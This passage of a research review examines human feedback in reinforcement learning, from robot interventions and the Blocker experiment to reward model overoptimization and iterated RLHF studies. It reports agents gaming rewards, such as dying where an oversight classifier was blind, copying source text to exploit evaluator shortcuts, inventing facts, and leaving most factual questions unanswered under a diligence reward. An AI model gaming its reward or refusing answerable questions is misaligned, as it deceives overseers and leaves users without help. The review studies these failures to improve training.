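Feedback also arrives late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues, who set COACH's delay to about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep neural networks, needed a delay of just over a second and treats the right value as specific to the trainer and the task. In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers move a mouse up and down a scale throughout training instead of pressing keys. Because this feedback is continuous, the method assumes the same constant delay for every trainer.

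### Taking over the controls

When a reward or punishment isn't informative enough, a person can show the agent what to do. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. But the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. If a driving policy trained this way drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a position the expert was never in, makes a bigger mistake there, and drifts further.

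*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, which collects the missing data. In each of several rounds, the policy acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy trains on all the examples collected so far. The paper reports tests on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the training data gradually come to match the situations that the learner creates. The same basic argument supports collecting fresh comparisons from a language model.

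People find it awkward to keep naming the right action while a robot does something else, so later variants let them step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how these variants differ. In HG-DAgger, the human supervisor decides when to take control. ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is. RLIF adds reinforcement learning by treating the start of an intervention as a punishment, so the person's corrections don't have to be nearly perfect.

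*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, the best-known system to combine interventions with reinforcement learning. An operator first steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a classifier that gives a reward only when camera images show that the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise.

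During practice, the operator watches and can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves in three dimensions. The system stores human demonstrations separately from the robot's experience, and draws half of each training batch from each store. Corrections go into both stores, so they have more influence than the robot's own attempts. Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise leave the robot alone. If the operator keeps guiding the robot all the way to success, especially early on, the algorithm overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable.

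The comparison policies learned by imitation. For most tasks they used HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
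| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time on every task and took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with averages of 49.7% and 9.6 seconds for imitation. The share of time the operator spent in control fell to zero during training, but it did not fall consistently under HG-DAgger.

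Luo and colleagues also tested whether the corrections had to be live. On three tasks, they replaced the corrections with more demonstrations recorded beforehand, using 200 instead of 20. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot had also learned from demonstrations alone, because correcting a whip live would have been impractical. Live corrections seem to matter most on tasks where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and touches.

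This is good evidence for keeping people involved, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a correction contains different information from a full demonstration and the researchers didn't match the hours of human work. Corrections alone weren't enough, since HG-DAgger did poorly with a similar number of them. The robot also needed a reward and the freedom to find its own solutions.

### Robots in 2026

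Much recent work tries to get the same benefit from less human effort. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a second agent to intervene and tests it on five tasks with a real robot arm. Average success was 8.6% higher than with HIL-SERL, and there were 57% fewer human interventions. In its successor, *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do, and when to return control, while a person stands by in case something goes wrong.

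Several groups now start from a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot using such a model practised for six hours while GPT-5.6 Terra chose its tasks and judged its success. People had to step in on only 30 of the 456 attempts, just to put the scene back in order. Average success over five runs, as assessed by people afterwards, rose from 55% to 71.9% with almost no human feedback during training.

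These numbers don't support a ranking of the methods. *BEE* (2026) compares several of them on one robot with equal amounts of robot data, and cautions that even then the intervention rates are not directly comparable. The studies also involve few people, so an operator's skill could easily affect the results. In *Q-OIL* (2026), the main benchmark used a simulated evaluator, four people intervened on simulated robots, and one person made all the interventions on the real arm.

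The operator's skill matters more as robots get more complicated. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots with dexterous hands. When an operator takes over, their pose often doesn't match the robot's, so the recorded correction includes the operator's fumbling. ROVE therefore treats interventions as data of mixed quality and tries to separate the useful recovery from the noise.

### Task success and human values

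Almost all of these experiments measure task success, such as lines cleared, parts inserted or seconds taken. They support the claim that live human involvement can make a policy more capable, but they provide very little evidence about values. Although the TurtleBot's trainer chose the behaviours and decided when the robot had learned them, that shows only that one person could get a robot to do a few simple things they wanted.

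Papers that use the language of values often measure task success too. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) aimed for "human-aligned" navigation and had people choose between recorded routes and give reasons, such as a safe distance from obstacles. Adding the resulting reward raised the rate of reaching the goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. This is a useful gain, but people gave the feedback offline, and the main results are success and path length rather than people's opinions of the finished robot.

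In HIL-SERL, the operator's corrections help the robot discover what works, and the algorithm can then replace the human's way of doing the task with a faster one. This works well when the classifier rewards everything the operator cares about. If the operator slowed down to protect something the classifier ignores, training could remove that caution.

### Blocking every catastrophic action

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment in this area that is most closely related to values. The researchers wanted an agent to learn without ever taking an action that a person would never accept, even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent has to try an action before it can learn that the action is bad.

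Researchers tested human intervention on three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training.

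Unsupervised agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent can earn extra points in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

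Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. An agent that had mastered Pong would stop entering the forbidden zone, gradually lose what it had learned about the penalty, and enter the zone again. Saunders and colleagues conclude that safety requires constant intervention, at least with the algorithms of the time. The catastrophes were also easy to prevent because the overseer could step in at the last moment, whereas many real mistakes happen long before the harm is visible.

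The bigger problem is human time, which they estimate with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which took roughly four hours to collect. But an agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, to teach one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the estimate is at least a year.

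The better the agent behaves, the harder it is to collect examples of it behaving badly. Newer vision models would probably reduce the number of examples needed. HIL-SERL, which starts from a pretrained vision model, trained its success classifier on about 1,200 images. But that classifier was generally a little over 95% accurate, which is enough to provide a reward but far too low for a system that must never miss a catastrophe.

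Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, or calling the overseer only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The second approach would save a lot of time in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the overseer would be needed only when the agent was about to enter a new room. But it would require an algorithm that recognises every new danger in time to call the overseer.

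## Why a fixed reward model fails as the policy changes

A reward model can misjudge some kinds of output, as the Blocker misjudged some actions in Road Runner. It learns from the outputs that evaluators compared, but reinforcement learning then changes the policy until it produces different outputs, which the reward model must also score. Researchers call this change in the outputs distribution shift.

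Suppose evaluators compare answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then starts writing 800-word answers, which score highly even when most of the text is padding, because no evaluator has marked down an answer like that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

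A few comparisons of the new answers could correct the reward model. The main technical argument for continual feedback is that many of the reward model's important mistakes concern outputs the policy only starts producing during training, so evaluators can't judge them in advance.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Christiano and colleagues designed their system so that the reward model could keep up with the policy. Three processes ran at once, and none waited for the others to finish:

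- The policy played a game or controlled a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
- The system picked pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person.
- The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions became the policy's rewards.

The reward therefore changed while the policy was learning from it, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward and, on the robotics tasks, gave the policy a small bonus for varying its actions.

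For each pair of one- to two-second clips, the evaluator could choose one, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge. The reward model learned much less per judgement from single frames than from clips. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a while to work out what was happening.

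To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions differed most. A pair in which the models gave clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred would be chosen before one with 72%, 70% and 68%. This was meant to focus human feedback where the reward was most uncertain, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Later researchers have looked for better ways to choose.

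The rate of labelling fell as training went on. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. After T frames of training, the rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had halved after 2 million frames and fallen to a quarter after 6 million. The Atari schedule started with 500 comparisons and declined more slowly. Christiano and colleagues were balancing two needs: a reasonable reward model from the beginning, and enough later labels to correct it as the agent reached new situations. In Atari, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old ones wouldn't drown out the new.

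With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because evaluators rewarded progress toward overtaking. Human labels were usually somewhat less useful than the same number of simulated ones, possibly in part because contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate labels on a narrow range of situations. Even feedback meant to be continual can therefore miss much of what the policy does.

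### Freezing the feedback

Christiano and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed one at a time. In the version they called "no online queries", all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program simulated the labels by preferring whichever clip had the higher true reward. Each robotics task used 700 labels and each Atari game used 5,500, except that the Atari runs without online queries used 5,000. Because the amounts of feedback were almost equal and there was no human error, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of timing.

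The offline version did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player usually misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

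The follow-up paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) supports this. It reports persistent reward hacking only when the preference feedback was frozen, and credits live human feedback with preventing it.

These results are strong for games and simulated robots, but that setting is close to a worst case for offline feedback. The policies began by acting at random, so the first clips looked nothing like competent play. A language model already writes fluent text when reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from that starting point, so distribution shift should be smaller. Experiments on language models with real raters are needed to measure how much fresh feedback helps in that setting.

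Success with live feedback also doesn't prove that the reward model has captured the goal. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The function may give useful rewards only in situations the original policy encountered while learning.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) looked for this problem in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and a pandemic. New policies trained with its repaired reward functions could reach near-optimal performance in all three. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. Once people stop giving feedback, the reward model is fixed again, and further training can take the policy beyond what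 the reward model covers.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed reward model goes wrong. Measuring the true quality of the outputs at many points would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a simulated evaluator, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised outputs for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

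The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem. Lambert describes a check that Anthropic used in 2022, in which researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one, and scored it with both. This can expose errors that only one of the reward models makes, but not errors that both share.

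Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays the same, writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. In both cases the researchers measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n there is a formula for the divergence:

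KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

All logarithms here are natural. With one answer the divergence is 0, and with 1,000 it is about 5.9. The gain in gold score, R, followed a simple curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails when d is very small, since its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

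To find each peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

d = a / 2b, where R = a² / 4b

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so

d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b e^(a/b − 1)

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for simple arithmetic, quality peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence is then 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from 60,000 raises the divergence to 10 and lowers the gain to 1.16, so generating more than 40 times as many answers produces a slightly worse result.

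For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.48. It drops to 1.35 by d = 8 and disappears by d = 12.2, even though the proxy score may have risen the whole way.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also seems to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it fits methods like direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. These methods have no separate reward model, so removing it doesn't prevent overoptimization.

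### What the reward model gets wrong

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was a muddled one about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. So the gold model made mistakes too. The curves show how a policy drifts away from the preferences of a simulated evaluator, but they would miss any bad answer that both models wrongly scored highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels people give can also differ from what they really want, a gap their experiment leaves out.

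Larger reward models had a lower b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise any sooner. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping: it limited how far the policy moved without improving quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the KL penalty could depend heavily on their training settings.

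More recent experiments suggest that with a KL penalty, quality may level off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. They calculated the share of the rise in proxy score that was not matched by a rise in gold score. For example, if the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the unmatched share is 50%. By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score had fallen very little from its peak.

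A stable average can hide large changes in accuracy, though. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One rewarded confident detail, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The other rewarded displays of diligence. Policies trained against it made up much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. An evaluator reading outputs during training might have noticed either habit quickly, but someone who had only compared the starting models' answers could not have known which one would develop.

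### Renewing the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if people supplied new labels in rounds. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term, b d log k, is the benefit of renewing the reward model. In the example above, a policy that moved 4.48 in one round gained 1.79. Four rounds would add 0.4 × 4.48 × log 4, or about 2.48, for a total of 4.28.

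This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It implies that each new round contributes as much as the first, without limit, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. They also expect one kind of error to persist. Reward models are somewhat noisy even on familiar outputs, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing an output that scored too high by chance, and fresh data doesn't change that in their formula.

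Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a simulated evaluator. The policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the large reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy. They repeated nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

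Renewing the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero at the same divergences, and the proxy and true scores were much closer together. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

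How the researchers used the data mattered most. Training each reward model on comparisons from every round worked better than training it on only the latest round or on a mixed sample of the same size. Averaging the old and new reward models, or using them together, was no better than using the newest one alone, at least when the models were small. With reward models of 160 million parameters, some of these combinations did almost as well as pooling all the data.

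The starting point for each round also mattered, and the most reliable choice was to discard the trained policy and restart from the original fine-tuned model. When the researchers kept training the previous policy, it often failed to recover from overoptimization in earlier rounds, even with a better reward model. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Fresh feedback seems to be better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it. Asghari and colleagues made the same two choices in their batched method.

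Part of the improvement came from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had trained on about four times as many comparisons as the first one. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on that many comparisons of the starting model's answers. More labels can help a lot even when the policy never changes. In a best-of-64 test, Wang and colleagues found that the unmatched share of the proxy's gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

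However, the versions that used only the latest comparisons, or a sample of the same size, still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, even though each of their reward models had learned from no more data than the original. Fresh comparisons therefore probably help even without a larger training set, although the earlier rounds had also used labels to produce the policies whose answers the evaluator was now judging.

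### When retraining repeats a mistake

Retraining on the policy's own outputs doesn't always correct the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can even reinforce the errors the policy exploits. A reward model that is too small can't fit every kind of output, so correcting its scores for one kind may create errors in another. Which scores get corrected depends on what the policy produces, and the policy keeps shifting towards outputs that the reward model currently scores too highly.

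Ordinary training ignores how the policy's current outputs will affect later versions of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive the extra term that accounting for this effect adds to the policy's reward. The term is negative for outputs whose scores would fall once the reward model had trained on them, which discourages the policy from exploiting reward model errors that the next round would correct.

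In a small simulation, ordinary training with repeated updates approached the best solution and then drifted away, while training with the extra term reached it and stayed there. The drift was less of a problem with larger reward models. In a test with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, another model rated the corrected version better in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But that version used the simulated evaluator to help choose which outputs to learn from. A more practical version, which estimated the correction from changes in the reward model, won 55%. The proof also assumes that training the reward model has a single best solution, which isn't true of large neural networks. The work shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not that it is common in large systems.

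Some newer methods update the reward model during training without new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move towards updating the reward model and the policy together, and proposes a self-supervised version that learns from the current policy's responses. This may reduce distribution shift, but the reward model still can't learn preferences that people have never expressed.

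Another option is to use better judgements directly in the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random share of outputs and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had overrated an output by too much. They made the penalties larger when checks were rarer, so that the average penalty for a given error stayed the same. Checking 2% of outputs with severe penalties produced policies that beat the starting model 67.2% of the time, hardly better than the 66.6% without checks. Checking 20% with mild penalties raised this to 71.4%. The researchers attributed part of the difference to the rare, very large penalties, which let a few outputs dominate each update. The better result also needed ten times as many gold judgements, which would be expensive if people had to make them.

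## Fresh human labels for language models: continuous collection and collection in rounds

Experiments with simulated evaluators can show how a reward model becomes outdated, but not how people behave when researchers ask them for judgements week after week. Studying people is expensive because every run with continual feedback needs its own supply of human labels. Ziegler and colleagues paid for several such runs in 2019, using evaluators from Scale AI and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

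Two of the four tasks concerned style. The model continued a passage from a book, and evaluators picked the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In all four tasks, evaluators chose the best of four outputs.

### Labels that arrive during training

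In the online version, evaluators first labelled outputs of the starting model, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. Labelling then continued while the policy trained, on this schedule:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

Here l(n) is the number of labels the system needs before the policy writes its nth output. N₀ is the number collected before reinforcement learning starts, N is the total for the run, and T is the number of outputs the policy writes (2 million). If the evaluators fell behind, training paused. To make this less likely, the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them.

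Suppose N is 60,000, as in the largest runs, and N₀ is 10,000, chosen for illustration. A quarter of the way through, the system needs 10,000 + 50,000 × (1 − 0.75²) = 31,875 labels. It needs 47,500 at the halfway point, 56,875 at three-quarters and 60,000 at the end. The first quarter adds nearly 22,000 labels and the last quarter only about 3,000.

The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, each time starting from the original language model and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. Because most labels arrived early, about half of the retrainings fell in the first 30% of the run. If the new labels were divided into 20 equal parts, the last retraining came 78% of the way through. The reward model then stayed fixed for the policy's final 450,000 or so outputs, so even in this version, where people labelled throughout, the last fifth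 of training was offline.

Setting N₀ equal to N gives the offline version. To compare the two, the researchers had each policy respond to 1,024 test passages. Three evaluators judged each one, and the majority decided.

| Task | Labels per policy | Evaluators preferred online | Evaluators preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
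| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no real difference on the style tasks. These tasks needed very little feedback, since policies trained offline with 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained with 20,000. The starting model's continuations probably already varied enough in mood and detail that evaluators could teach the desired style by labeling those alone.

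The advantage on summaries is harder to assess. Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that evaluators preferred the online policy on Reddit posts 71% of the time, but their detailed results give 64%, and they don't explain the difference. They also scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Online training gained about 3 points on news articles but only 0.1 on Reddit posts. They caution in a footnote that the gap may be largely noise, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human labels is expensive.

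That warning applies to the human comparisons too. On Reddit posts, the policy trained online with 60,000 labels beat the one trained online with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse, so differences between runs can apparently move a result 10 points from an even split. The online advantage was 14 or 15 points. Its appearance on both kinds of text is some reassurance, but two pairs of runs can't establish how large it is.

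### Why evaluators rewarded copying

Evaluators preferred the online policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues were right to find this worrying, because the policy had learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the original text on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Evaluators liked the first three sentences of the text slightly better than the policy's summaries.

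Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying policy made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 6 of each for the starting model. The instructions told evaluators to mark down inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. When the starting model happened to copy a sentence, the result was usually accurate, so evaluators preferred it and the policy learned to copy more.

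This doesn't explain why evaluators also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some evaluators took a shortcut by mainly checking whether sentences appeared in the article, which is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair.

The fresh labels therefore measured something slightly different from what the researchers wanted, and collecting more of them reinforced the habit. The win rates have the same weakness because they came from the same workforce whose labels had trained the policy. A policy better adapted to the evaluators' shortcuts would have scored higher with them, even if its summaries were no more useful.

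### The trouble with continuous collection

The researchers failed to catch the copying partly because labels came in continuously. Scale AI normally checks its workers by mixing in questions with known answers. Here, those questions used outputs from the starting model, so they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed. Scale AI also had to return labels quickly enough to keep training going. By the time it identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model. Sometimes nobody noticed a drop in label quality until the run was over.

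In an early version that asked for scores from 1 to 10, people's scores drifted as they got used to the new policy's outputs. Comparisons are less prone to this drift.

The other difficulties were in the engineering. Labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran as one system, which was much more complicated to build than three separate programs, and a bug in any part could break the whole run. It was also hard to improve one part at a time. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to investigate and fix a problem, then switch back.

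One bug showed that the evaluators' presence gave little protection. While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what evaluators liked least. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept writing natural sentences. Because the instructions told evaluators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even in response to innocent prompts.

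Because the reward was reversed, the more reliably evaluators marked down obscene text, the more strongly training encouraged it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. An evaluator who can only choose the best of four outputs cannot report that all four are obscene. The researchers suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

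Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched feedback was the right compromise. The labels for each round can take days to arrive, which leaves time to check them, and researchers can work on the reward model separately. They also cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

Their experiment doesn't show how much better the labels could have been with more time. They had expected online collection to be crucial, so they used the same fast turnaround for the offline labels. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out one of the main advantages of slower collection.

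### Moving to rounds

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the slower approach, collection in rounds, for Reddit summaries. They alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to evaluators and retraining the models on all comparisons collected so far. They called this "offline", but it was batched feedback because people kept judging outputs from newer policies.

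The researchers used the extra time to supervise the evaluators closely. New recruits went through paid training, in which they compared their choices with the researchers' and learned why the researchers had made some of theirs. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, evaluators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

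Evaluators may gradually change their standards during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons in most batches between a summary written by a person and one from the supervised model, which had only learned to imitate people's summaries. A change over time in which of the two evaluators preferred would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but their preference stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and would be useful in any project that relies on people's judgements for months.

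The resulting policies were much better. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The policies also no longer stood out for copying. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy shared slightly less of its wording with the posts than the supervised model of the same size did. But the researchers had also used larger models, started from supervised training and changed the algorithm, so the improvement can't be credited to batches alone.

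The labels were also less fresh than the description suggests. The researchers trained four successive sets of reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Adding up the paper's label counts shows that fewer than a quarter of the 64,700 included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The rest involved human-written summaries, supervised models or best-of-n sampling. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

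The reward model can still go wrong between rounds. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to different degrees against the third version of their reward model and had people judge the summaries. With more training, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same pattern with a simulated evaluator in place of real ones.

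High agreement with the researchers also affects whose values the labels reflect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that projects like this one and InstructGPT treat evaluators as an extension of the researchers' judgement. Stiennon and colleagues openly define their goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Frequent contact with evaluators makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that continual human involvement mostly carries forward the standard a small group set at the start.

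### A controlled test with weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the value of fresh labels. The study was done at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful one.

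The comparisons came from three kinds of model:

- The starting model supplied 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.
- The same model with best-of-n sampling, usually choosing from 16 replies, supplied 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmfulness.
- Policies trained with reinforcement learning supplied 22,000, all for helpfulness. The researchers updated these policies roughly once a week for about five weeks.

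At each update, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data and used those to train new policies. They called this "iterated online" training, but it was batched feedback too, because each round produced new models rather than adjusting the existing ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so they offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

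Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones trained without them. But the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two policies, changing only the data used to train the reward model. The first reward model learned from the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of the starting model's replies. The second learned from the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

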